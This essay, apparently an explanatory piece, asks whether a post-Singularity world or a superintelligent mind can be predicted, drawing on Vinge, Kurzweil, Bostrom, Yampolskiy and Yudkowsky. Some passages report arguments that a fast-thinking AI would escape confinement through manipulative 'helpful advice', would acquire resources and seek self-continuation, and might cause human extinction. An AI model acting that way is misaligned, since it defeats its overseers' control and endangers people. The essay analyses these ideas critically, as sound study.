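# Can the Singularity be described in advance? Prediction, posthuman minds and the charge of unfalsifiability

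## What is the Singularity, and what would count as describing it?

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a supposed transition in history that follows the creation of intelligence greater than human. The argument for it is that human brains have produced all existing technology, so a mind that thinks better should also invent better, and could invent a still better mind. Writers disagree about whether this will happen, how fast, and whether anyone can describe the resulting world in advance. Some hold that nobody can describe it in detail. Others have written books about the minds, bodies and economies of the beings who would live in it, and critics complain that no observation could ever show those books to be wrong.

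### Where the word came from

The term goes back to *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, so the phrase could equally be his or von Neumann's. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines and, read strictly, is not about prediction either, since it leaves open whether somebody might work out how human affairs would go on instead.

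"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis for a point near which a function settles toward no value, not even infinity. It is unclear whether Ulam intended this sense, but on the next page he describes von Neumann's forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. According to Ulam, von Neumann guessed right about most of the events leading to the Second World War and most of the military events during it, but then wrongly expected another calamity to follow almost immediately.

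The idea of the ultraintelligent machine came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who defined it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He did not claim in this argument that the result would be unknowable. In his opinion, the machine would even have to embody meaning and memory physically, in a way he explained by adapting the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies in the brain.

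Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he published a 900-word column about it in the magazine *Omni*. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the main part of it under the headword *Singularity*. The column is partly a novelist's complaint that, with greater minds on the way, realistic stories about an interstellar future had become impossible. Anyone setting a story more than a century ahead, Vinge wrote, needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back. Vinge called the coming change "impenetrable", like the knotted space-time inside a black hole.

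Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four routes to the Singularity: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought von Neumann had been thinking of normal progress, and he distinguished his own view from that. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote. In a 1995 interview, which Elon University quotes, he gave a different reason for the name, that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". These remarks define the Singularity differently, and much later confusion comes from that difference.

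Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the word to a far larger readership with *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition sets no limit on foresight. Kurzweil's case rests on a regular curve, with the rate of progress doubling every decade, so anyone can use it to calculate future progress. If the first decade of this century counts as twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and each later decade counts as twice the one before, the tenth counts as 10,240 years. The total for the century is 20,460, close to the 20,000 years of progress that Kurzweil expects.

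### Three schools that do not agree

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term. In one of them, progress becomes infinite in a finite time. Hardly anyone believes this, but the word suggests it, and Sandberg regretted that people dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because of it. In a simple model of growth, one exponent determines whether this happens. Suppose that knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential, and X is finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at the time T = X₀^(1−φ) / (g(φ−1)), where X₀ is the starting stock, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

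Kurzweil's basic curve is exponential. Tim Tyler, in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, objects that an exponential curve has no special point, since every stretch looks like every other. Kurzweil grants that growth stays finite, and claims only that it will look like a rupture to people who have not enhanced their brains. The name "Singularity" therefore fits his version rather badly, but this does not weaken his forecast.

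Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, offered a more useful classification in a 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He identified three schools of thought about the Singularity, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

- *Accelerating Change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that people expect change at the pace they are used to, while technology feeds on itself and speeds up. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, so a forecaster can date new inventions, AI included, with fair precision.
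- *Event Horizon* is Vinge's. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version the future after that is absolutely unpredictable, because only an equal mind could foresee what a superhuman one would do.
- *Intelligence Explosion* belongs to Good and to Yudkowsky himself. The core claim is the feedback loop in which smarter minds make smarter minds. In the strong version each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and progress runs at the speed of transistors until it meets physical limits.

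The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends the present trend in computing power to the year 2099. At some point along that trend, machines become smarter than people. The curve then depends on what those machines do, which the Event Horizon school says nobody can know. The Intelligence Explosion school objects instead that progress would leave the old curve as soon as machines did the research. These two schools also disagree with each other, because to claim that a runaway process will continue up to the limits of physics is already to predict something about a world that contains superhuman minds.

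The schools are still worth distinguishing because they use "singularity" to mean different things. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that the world was now in the singularity, which he described as one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. That is the Accelerating Change view, whereas Vinge used the word for the point at which people would have to discard their models.

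### Must the Singularity be unpredictable?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had separated these ideas nine years before Yudkowsky. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), and 13 did. Bostrom's comment, which Tyler quotes in part, distinguishes three meanings of "Singularity". *Verticality* is a point at which technology develops extremely fast. *Superintelligence* is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. *Unpredictability* is a point beyond which nobody can predict anything, "except maybe what we can deduce directly from physics".

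Suppose that progress goes nearly vertical and superhuman machines appear, but someone turns out to have forecast the result quite well. Either there was no Singularity, or there was one and Vinge was wrong to call it unpredictable. Bostrom considered the choice purely verbal, but thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition.

Bostrom (1997) had given a sharper reason the year before, in a mailing-list message headed *Re: Black Goo*. He pointed out that a Singularity defined by the failure of prediction exists only relative to an observer. It would not occur for anyone who could make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, however much the world was changing around them. This objection seems decisive, because whether an event took place should not depend on how good a forecaster one is. It is more sensible to use "Singularity"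 for the transition that follows greater-than-human intelligence, which agrees with Vinge's remark about its essence, and to use a separate term for the failure of foresight. A *prediction horizon* is a point in time beyond which present models are supposed to give no usable forecast. Whether the Singularity brings a prediction horizon with it is then open to argument.

### The beings in question

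A few more terms refer to what a description of the Singularity would cover. A *superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every intellectual task. *Transhumanism* is the view that humans can and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits, and a *transhuman* is someone who has begun to do so but is still recognizably human. A *posthuman* is a descendant or creation of humans whose capacities lie far outside the present human range. Writers use these terms loosely, and Yudkowsky, for example, calls any smarter-than-human mind transhuman.

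A *post-biological mind* is one that runs on something other than living tissue. Engineers might build it from scratch or copy it from a brain. The second method is *whole brain emulation*, which means running a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The terms "posthuman" and "post-biological" overlap but differ in meaning. Genetic engineering might produce a posthuman made entirely of living tissue, while an emulation of an ordinary person, run at ordinary speed, would be post-biological but have only ordinary human abilities.

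### Six levels of description

In the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil asks how people, whose brains each perform between 10^16 and 10^19 calculations per second, could imagine what a civilization that performs 10^60 will be capable of thinking and doing in 2099. He estimates the civilization's computing power 94 years ahead but doubts that anyone can imagine its thoughts. The estimate and the doubt can both hold, because total computing power and individual thoughts belong to different levels of description. Most of what forecasters have tried to describe falls into six such levels.

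| Level | What the forecast fixes | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | When something happens | Greater-than-human intelligence arrives no earlier than 2005 and no later than 2030 | Vinge |
| Physical limit | What no technology can exceed | A one-kilogram computer peaks at about 10^42 calculations per second | *Epilogue* |
| Aggregate quantity | A total for a whole population or economy | Civilization in 2099 performs 10^60 calculations per second | *Epilogue* |
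| Structure of minds and bodies | How the beings are put together | Minds copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem | Vinge |
| Particular choices | What one being does on one occasion | The chess computer Deep Blue moves next to a named square | Yudkowsky |
| Felt experience | What life is like for the being itself | A mind that has grown for thousands of years feels little kinship with the person it once was | Vinge |

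Two of the examples need a qualification. Yudkowsky mentions the chess move as something that, according to the Event Horizon view, a weaker player cannot forecast, and Vinge poses the point about kinship as a question. Even so, a striking amount of the table comes from Vinge. He expects people to discard their models, yet in the same paper he gives a range of dates and a fairly specific account of how posthuman minds would be organized.

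The answer to "Can it be described?" may therefore differ at each level. Physical limits do not depend on what anyone wants or how clever they are. Sandberg's example is that nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of the time elapsed, and any growth that needs matter and space must eventually slow to about that pace. If the physics is right, this limit applies even to a superintelligence. Bostrom's definition of Unpredictability already makes an exception for deductions from physics. A chess move is at the other extreme, because it depends on the ability that the forecaster lacks.

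Dates come first in the table, but they are often harder to predict than the effects of the event being dated, so the rows should not be read as going from easiest to hardest. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* gives the example of a nuclear bomb wired to a random trigger, whose damage anyone can describe even though nobody can predict when it will explode. The more distant future is also sometimes easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom (2009) observes in *The Future of Humanity* that we may be unable to predict where a traveler will be one hour into a journey, yet able to predict that she will be at her destination after five.

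Bostrom also sets a low bar for what counts as prediction. The future is predictable to some degree if we can rule out even one scenario, or if we have some basis for calling one set of probabilities more reasonable than another. By that standard, a description of posthuman life only has to rule out some possibility and give a reason for doing so.

### What it means for a forecast to be falsifiable

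Whether a forecast is well supported is a separate question from whether anyone can check it. Anybody can check a guess at the lottery numbers within the week, but nobody has grounds for making one. Astronomers have excellent grounds for expecting the Sun to swell into a red giant in about five billion years, but they won't be alive to check.

The usual standard for checking comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed in 1934 that a claim belongs to empirical science only if it is *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would contradict it, and Dutch sailors found black swans in Australia in 1697. "It will rain tomorrow or it will not" is unfalsifiable because it fits any weather. Whether a claim is falsifiable is a separate question from whether it is true. The claim about rain is true,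 but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

Popper's test requires a *possible* observation, though people often take it to require one they could make now. Nobody could check a statement about mountains on the far side of the Moon until the Soviet probe Luna 3 photographed that side in 1959. The statement was already falsifiable before then, but not yet testable. In a puzzle due to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, by contrast, everything in the universe doubles in size overnight, including rulers and eyeballs, and every physical force adjusts to match. No instrument could ever detect the difference, so the claim that it happened is untestable in principle.

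Kurzweil's figure for 2099 can be checked in principle, like a claim about mountains on the Moon, because someone alive then could compare it with the machines running at the time. Vinge's range of dates can be checked sooner. Claims about felt experience are harder to classify. Even if an observer recorded everything a posthuman did and reported about itself, philosophers would still dispute whether any such record could contradict a claim about what it felt.

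## Can we predict a mind more intelligent than our own?

The claim that the Singularity must bring a prediction horizon with it comes mostly from Vinge's 1993 paper. Vinge makes the case in passing, between other matters, so it needs some reconstruction:

1. Technology will soon create minds with greater than human intelligence.
2. These minds will then drive progress, and will create still more intelligent minds at ever shorter intervals.
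3. The models people now use to forecast the future describe a world in which human beings drive progress.
4. People cannot replace those models with better ones, because only a mind as capable as the new minds could work out what they will do.
5. So nobody with a merely human mind can describe in advance what will follow.

Vinge argues explicitly that greater minds will arrive and that progress will speed up. The point about models is an interpretation of his remark that at the Singularity "our models must be discarded". He barely states the claim that people can't replace those models, but the conclusion depends on it. People often replace a discarded model with a better one. For example, physicists' predictions improved when they replaced Newton's mechanics with special relativity for objects moving near the speed of light.

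Vinge's main analogy doesn't show that a more intelligent mind would be unpredictable either. He writes that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such experiments faster still would bring another jump of the same kind. This is a reason to expect rapid change, which can be quite predictable.

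Vinge's evidence for opacity comes from novelists, as it did in his *Omni* column. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in some detail what technology might do, increasingly met "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge had met it himself after writing his early story "Bookworm, Run!", and *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, reprints his account. The important sequel would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. When Vinge tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

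Campbell was probably right about the story, but a novelist has an unusually hard job. To write a character cleverer than themselves, novelists have to come up with the character's clever choices and convey what being that character feels like, which are the things we would expect a human author to get wrong. An economist estimating total energy use doesn't need to know either of them.

Vinge also hoped for more foresight than the strong conclusion allows. He thought people could still set the initial conditions of the Singularity, much as a small push can start an avalanche one way or another, though he admitted that the right push might be hard to identify. Bostrom argued in his 1998 comment that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, there is no reason to prefer one way of starting it over another.

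### Faster minds and better minds

The answer depends partly on what "more intelligent" means. Vinge uses *weak superhumanity* for a mind like a human one that runs faster, such as a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. *Strong superhumanity* involves more than speed. His example is a dog's mind run at very high speed. A thousand years of dog life would presumably not add up to any human insight, although Vinge allows that a cleverly rewired dog mind might produce a different result.

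Elsewhere in the paper, Vinge imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. At that rate a subjective year takes about 32 seconds, and the dog's thousand years would pass in under nine hours. A human mind running at that speed for three weeks would experience roughly 57,000 years, which helps explain why Vinge expects a weakly superhuman mind to burn out after a few weeks of outside time.

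Someone with enough time could in principle follow every thought of a weakly superhuman mind, because it has no thoughts of a kind that humans can't have. In practice it would still be unpredictable, because a forecaster who needs a year to retrace each half minute of its thinking will never get ahead of it. Accumulated knowledge also makes prediction harder. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes the observation that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated everything people in the twentieth could do, though both had the same kind of brain. So we couldn't forecast the particular inventions and choices of even a weakly superhuman mind.

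Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence had considered only the weak kind, and that the best guesses would come from thinking about the strong kind. The dog example makes it plausible that speed cannot make up for a missing ability. The dispute is over whether humans lack anything comparable. Hanson replied that people, unlike goldfish, can reason abstractly about other kinds of mind.

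Vinge himself made a confident prediction about a mind more capable than its forecasters. He argued that nobody could confine a fast-thinking mind for long, because over years of its own time it would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. He expected the advice to work even though he didn't know what it would be.

### The milder claim of 1998

Vinge had found that most people he talked to doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. The people who commented on his idea for Hanson in 1998 more often objected to the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of the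 claim and thought it was still very credible.

Vinge wrote that his intuition still favored the strong form, though he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and had come, over the previous five or ten years, to find a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human being, but an enormous unconscious organization underneath might supply it with extraordinarily good hunches. Vinge found such a creature fairly easy to imagine. He also gave several points in support of his intuition but conceded that some of them depended on assumptions about what superhumanity would be like, which is awkward for someone who thinks superhumanity is unknowable.

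Vinge explained the metaphor in even milder terms. He had used "singularity" to mean a point at which a simple model stops working and people need a more complicated one. On that reading, the Singularity would require a new description, and the metaphor doesn't imply that people couldn't find one.

On September 19, in a message that Hanson forwarded to a transhumanist mailing list, Vinge agreed that anyone who became greater than human would more properly regard the event as a horizon, but he kept the word "singularity" for those who stayed behind. He thought the change would very likely be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and that the natural flexibility of the human mind could not absorb it as it had absorbed earlier technology. He also disliked the suggestion that someone who went through the change would still be the same person, which he thought was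 like calling a child an enhanced version of a four-celled embryo, a possible but odd description.

Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that he found it hard to object to the new wording. He then turned to timing, arguing that most people would grant that our descendants might become very hard to envision over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines. This point drew little debate. On September 16, Hanson gave up trying to focus the discussion and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

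This was a little harsh, since it is fairly bold to expect a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human. But the mild claim, that future progress will be harder to understand than past progress, does rule out very little. Somebody could accept it and still write a long book about posthuman economies. The strong claim would make that book pointless, but defending it requires a better argument than Vinge had.

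### A proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has offered one. He argues that no person can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions that a smarter-than-human system will take, even if the person knows the system's final goals. His proof is short enough to give line by line:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
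2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, however, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. The supposition leads to a contradiction, so it is false.

The conclusion is only that no one can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Someone could predict 999 out of a thousand without contradicting the proof. Anyone can predict that a superintelligence will answer 56 when asked for the product of seven and eight, provided that it wants to give the right answer.

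Yampolskiy acknowledges that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, and that people can usually predict the overall behavior of an intelligent system without knowing the steps in between, just as they can predict what a gas will do without tracking its atoms. He also cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Finding the exact pattern in some of these systems requires running them step by step, but Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that the large-scale behavior could still be predictable once they ignored the small-scale detail.

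Another problem is that making the same decisions as a smarter mind implies being as smart only if the decisions match across every kind of problem. A ten-year-old who plays tic-tac-toe carefully will always draw against a careful superintelligence, but this doesn't show that the child is as smart. Arbital makes an exception of this sort for domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play.

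### Must a forecaster be able to make the choice?

The second line of the proof treats predicting a choice and coming up with it as the same ability, but in everyday life people can predict choices they couldn't have come up with themselves. A patient who has had the same complaint three times may know exactly which drug the doctor will prescribe. The patient is relying on the doctor's earlier decisions, and so could not predict the prescription for a new complaint.

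A copy would work even better than a record. Someone with Deep Blue's program and a faster computer could run the same calculation and read off its move before Deep Blue made it, provided both machines searched the position in exactly the same way. The person and the computer together could then play as well as Deep Blue, but nobody would call the person a grandmaster.

Recognizing a good idea is also often easier than having it. Many mathematicians can check a proof they could never have found, so a forecaster with a short list of candidate plans might pick out the best one, though getting the list would be difficult. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital on an even harder case, in which an agent wins by using options that people could not invent and would not understand even if they saw them in advance.

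So the second line is false as a general rule, but these exceptions don't help us much in predicting posthumans. Nobody today has a record of their decisions or a copy of their minds, and the choices that matter most would be new ones. Yampolskiy expects unpredictability to be greatest in novel domains. Predicting an unprecedented choice by an unfamiliar mind probably does require something close to the ability to make that choice.

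This still doesn't produce a prediction horizon, because people have never been able to predict every choice of minds equal to their own. Yudkowsky points out that predicting every move of an ordinary chess opponent would also require foreseeing the opponent's oversights and errors, which is a problem in psychology more than in chess. Yampolskiy's supporting results also apply at every level of intelligence. Rice's theorem, for example, establishes that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will show some given kind of behavior. The theorem covers stupid programs as well as clever ones, and it doesn't stop anyone from working out what a particular program will do. People already forecast traffic and elections without being able to foresee the exact choices of everyone involved.

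### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Yudkowsky approached the problem differently in 2008, using a journey much like that of Bostrom's traveler. A friend offers to drive him to the airport in a strange city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is sure they will reach the airport, and he would be just as sure if the friend's house were on the other side of town. The friend chooses the turns to reach the airport, so the destination is easier to predict than the route.

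The same pattern occurs in much simpler systems. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict tomorrow's room temperature fairly well without knowing when the heating will switch on. The prediction only requires a process that adjusts its actions to reach a fixed result and has enough power to reach it.

Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for how a forecaster's beliefs change when the mind being predicted is smarter than the forecaster. The forecaster becomes less confident about the mind's exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. The standard example is chess, where one can quantify both levels of confidence.

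Competitive players have Elo ratings, which come from their past results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the formula for the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With equal ratings, d is 0 and E is 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and 400 gives about 0.91. At d = 800 the exponent is −2, so E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over a hundred games that could mean 98 wins and two draws, or 99 wins and a loss.

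The calculation does not predict how the stronger player will win. The formula contains only the two ratings, so it gives the same answer for a cautious player and a reckless one with the same rating. White has 20 legal first moves. If a novice regarded 20 moves as equally likely at each of 40 turns, the chance of guessing the whole sequence would be about one in 10^52.

Modern programs are much further ahead than 800 points. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal estimates a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating the program Stockfish, but thinks the true figure is lower still, about equal to the odds of stumbling on a bug in the code. Treated as an expected score in the formula, 1 in 1.3 million corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 points. In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, the author would bet a life's savings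 on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in less than 24 hours, against all the world's grandmasters working together.

A person can be confident about how a game will end while knowing little about each move in it. Yudkowsky devised a thought experiment about this, and Arbital has a version with Deep Blue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a novice writes down a probability for every legal move. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The novice's expectations about the next move are the same against either opponent, yet the novice expects to lose to Deep Blue and should easily beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue plays worse than the novice, who would at least choose the best move he could see every time.

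The novice should also react to a surprising move differently depending on which machine made it. Suppose the opponent makes a move that the novice gave a one percent chance. If the opponent is RandomBlue, the move was drawn at random and is probably bad, so the novice can relax. If it is Deep Blue, the program must have scored that move above all the others, so it is probably better than anything the novice had noticed.

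The difference arises because Deep Blue's moves depend on which moves are good, while RandomBlue's depend only on the novice's opinion. The novice's list of probabilities doesn't contain this fact. Someone with unlimited computing power could follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and wouldn't need the separate belief that Deep Blue is good at chess. The belief is useful to everyone else, and it is falsifiable because Deep Blue could lose.

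According to a rule of thumb in Yampolskiy's paper, surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the mind being predicted. The rule may hold for moves, but it is wrong about results, which become less surprising as the gap widens.

### What the chess example takes for granted

The forecaster knows Deep Blue's goal because the programmers wrote it. The programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves, but they still knew it would try to win. Suppose instead that a program has an 800-point rating advantage, and the forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be playing to win or to lose, and equally good at both. Its expected score is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, the same as for two players of equal strength. Without knowing the goal, the forecaster can't use the program's skill to predict who will win.

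Chess also has fixed rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the chessboard, but knows that it won't knock the board over. Only the program's choice of legal moves is unpredictable. A posthuman, by contrast, would be constrained only by the laws of physics.

Chess also has an official score, since every finished game is a win, a loss or a draw. The forecast "White wins" doesn't distinguish between the vast number of final positions it covers, but players care about the result anyway. A civilization has no such score. Predicting that posthumans will get what they want doesn't describe their world unless we also know what they want.

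Finally, both players start with the same pieces. The main question in titotal's essay is how much material Stockfish would have to give up before an ordinary player could beat it. Stockfish couldn't win with only a king. Skill can make up for some disadvantage in resources, but the Elo formula doesn't measure how much.

### When nobody knows the goal

People usually extend the argument to posthumans through *instrumental convergence*, the idea that minds with very different final goals will want many of the same things as means to those goals. Energy, raw materials, computing power and continued existence are useful whether one wants to prove theorems or build cathedrals. If this is right, a forecaster could predict that a posthuman will gather energy without knowing what the energy is for.

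Arbital illustrates the idea with explorers who find an alien machine containing metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could guess that the metal keeps the pipes in shape and that the cables carry electricity efficiently. They might then conclude that intelligent beings designed the machine for some goal, even if they never learn what it was. An observer can therefore be more certain of an agent's methods than of its aims.

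But the explorers, unlike forecasters, have the machine in front of them. Recognizing a cable is much easier than predicting that there will be one. They also recognize only what relies on physics they understand. Instrumental convergence gives a much coarser forecast, such as "it will acquire and distribute energy somehow".

Yampolskiy goes further in the conclusion of his paper on unpredictability, where he writes that instrumental goals are universal, that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them, and that they all reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. This is a detailed prediction about minds whose decisions are supposed to be unpredictable, and "all" seems too strong. A mind that wanted to make one cup of tea and then switch itself off would need very little energy. A mind that valued leaving other things alone might refuse resources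 it could easily take. The forecast holds for goals that are hard to satisfy and that more resources always help to achieve, but a forecaster who doesn't know a mind's goal can't tell whether it is one of these.

A change of goals weakens the forecast less, because a mind that switches from proving theorems to building cathedrals still needs energy. The forecast fails only if the new goal is modest or the mind stops pursuing anything consistently.

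### Bostrom's forecasts

In his 1998 comment, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, Bostrom had made a more specific prediction that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonization, spreading outward as a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This applies instrumental convergence to space, since a larger sphere contains more matter and energy. It depends on the same condition. A superintelligence that could achieve its goal at home would have no reason to send anything out, and one that lost interest in expansion might stop. But a wave that had already left could be hard to recall, so a late change of mind might not stop its edge from advancing.

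Bostrom also expected that if several independent agents were competing, economic rationality would make some of their behavior predictable. This forecast requires less knowledge of the agents' goals than the others do. An agent that wastes its resources will tend to lose them to one that doesn't, whatever either of them wants, and this selection continues even if their goals drift. But economic reasoning mostly predicts how agents pursue their goals, and an observer who doesn't know those goals can't tell whether an agent is wasting its resources. A posthuman that turned a whole planet into sculpture might be ruining itself, or it might have saved its resources for that purpose. The forecast also depends on competition, and Bostrom suspected that there might not be any. If agents can copy and merge parts of themselves, as Vinge expected, it may not even be clear how many competitors there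 are.

Bostrom's most ambitious proposal was the *track hypothesis*. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence what they value. Advanced technology will give these beings great power to make the world conform to their values. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values, however intelligent it became. Each set of values that its creators might plausibly give it therefore defines an end state, or "attractor", in which the world contains as much as possible of whatever those values favor. History would get onto one of a small number of tracks and follow it to the end, and one could predict the end state just by working out what the creators would value.

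In symbols, let S be the set of all the states of the world that the superintelligence could bring about, and let V(s) be the value it places on a state s. The track hypothesis predicts the state s* in S for which V(s) is highest. This makes it fairly easy to see what could go wrong:

- If nobody knows V, nobody can identify s*. Bostrom admitted that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values that its creators never intended.
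- If V changes over time, s* moves with it, and the world may never settle.
- If several agents with different values share power, they may compromise on a state that none of them would have chosen.
- If many states are equally good according to V, the hypothesis doesn't pick between them.

Even with V known and constant, the calculation might be too hard for anyone. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligence that wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible. He didn't know what physical structure that would require, and he added that people who did know might still have no idea what the resulting experiences would feel like.

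The hypothesis therefore replaces a question about the far future with a nearer one about the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence. Most of the uncertainty remains, because the hypothesis depends heavily on the assumption that values stay fixed, which is itself a prediction about a mind more intelligent than our own. Bostrom argues that rebelling in favor of some worthier purpose is at most a human tendency, which a superintelligence need not share. That gives some reason to think a superintelligence could keep its values, but it doesn't establish that one would, particularly if it began as a human being who had changed his mind before.

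### Easy calls and hard calls

The most prominent recent use of the distinction between actions and outcomes is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they answer that it is impossible only in some respects. Nobody could predict Stockfish's moves without playing as well as Stockfish, but anybody can predict who will win. They likewise expect that as machines acting in the real world become smarter, it will become harder to predict their exact actions but easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

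*Book Review*, an online review that quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's book extensively, describes how they divide forecasts into easy and hard calls. They consider it hard to predict when and how someone will build a superintelligence, but easy to predict what will happen to humanity afterwards.

They hold that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict", because developers can't choose exactly what the systems they train end up wanting. The chess forecast depended on knowing the goal, but they argue that the goal hardly matters here, since for almost any set of preferences there are better uses for the available matter and energy than keeping humans alive.

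The probability of extinction is the sum, over all possible goals G, of P(G) × P(extinction given G), so the forecast depends on how likely each goal is as well as on how many goals lead to extinction. If extinction is nearly certain for nearly every goal, the sum is close to 1 unless the few harmless goals are likely. For example, if only one goal in a million leaves room for humans, but training has a 30 percent chance of producing such a goal, the probability of extinction is at most 70 percent.

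A lottery has the same structure. Anyone can predict that a particular ticket will lose, even though nobody can predict the winning number. That forecast is safe because the organizers have made every number equally likely. Yudkowsky and Soares need something similar to be roughly true of training, or at least for training not to favor the winning ticket much. They argue for this partly from the history of evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures who like ice cream and use birth control. Much of the disagreement is over whether training resembles evolution closely enough. The chess analogy can't settle this, because programmers chose the chess program's goal.

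*Book Review* agrees with most of the book but would add "probably" to its title. The reviewer also questions the picture of minds as steering toward destinations, because most intelligent people and most AIs steer little outside narrow domains such as games. They follow habits, let things play out and adjust now and then, which is sensible for a mind with limited computing power. If posthumans were like this, knowing their goals would help us predict them much less than knowing a driver's destination helps us predict the driver. But the reviewer expects a sufficiently advanced mind with ample resources to steer all the time.

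Others dispute that the call is easy. Kraus (2025) states the objection in the title of his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* is similarly blunt but grants that Yudkowsky is hard to dismiss.

A reader's comment on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* raises a different objection, arguing that the real world is chaotic in a way that chess is not. Small uncertainties grow quickly, so an advantage in intelligence may show up only on average and over a very long time. A much smarter meteorologist would still find it hard to beat a rival in a single forecast of the weather a year from now. A struggle for control of the world would likewise happen only once, and the smarter side might be unlucky. The Elo formula gives an average over many games, and even with a rating difference of d = 800 the stronger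 player sometimes loses.

The same reader also mentions that controlling the planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead. A mind that could control the weather would have little need to forecast it, and people could forecast it too if they knew what weather the mind wanted.

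## Could humans understand how a posthuman thinks and feels?

It is possible to understand a mind without being able to predict it, and the reverse. A reader of a detective story usually fails to guess the murderer but easily follows the detective's explanation. A dog that sees its owner pick up the leash correctly expects a walk, though it knows nothing about the doctor who told the owner to get more exercise. So even if the Singularity brought a prediction horizon, people might still understand posthumans afterwards, especially if the posthumans were willing to explain themselves.

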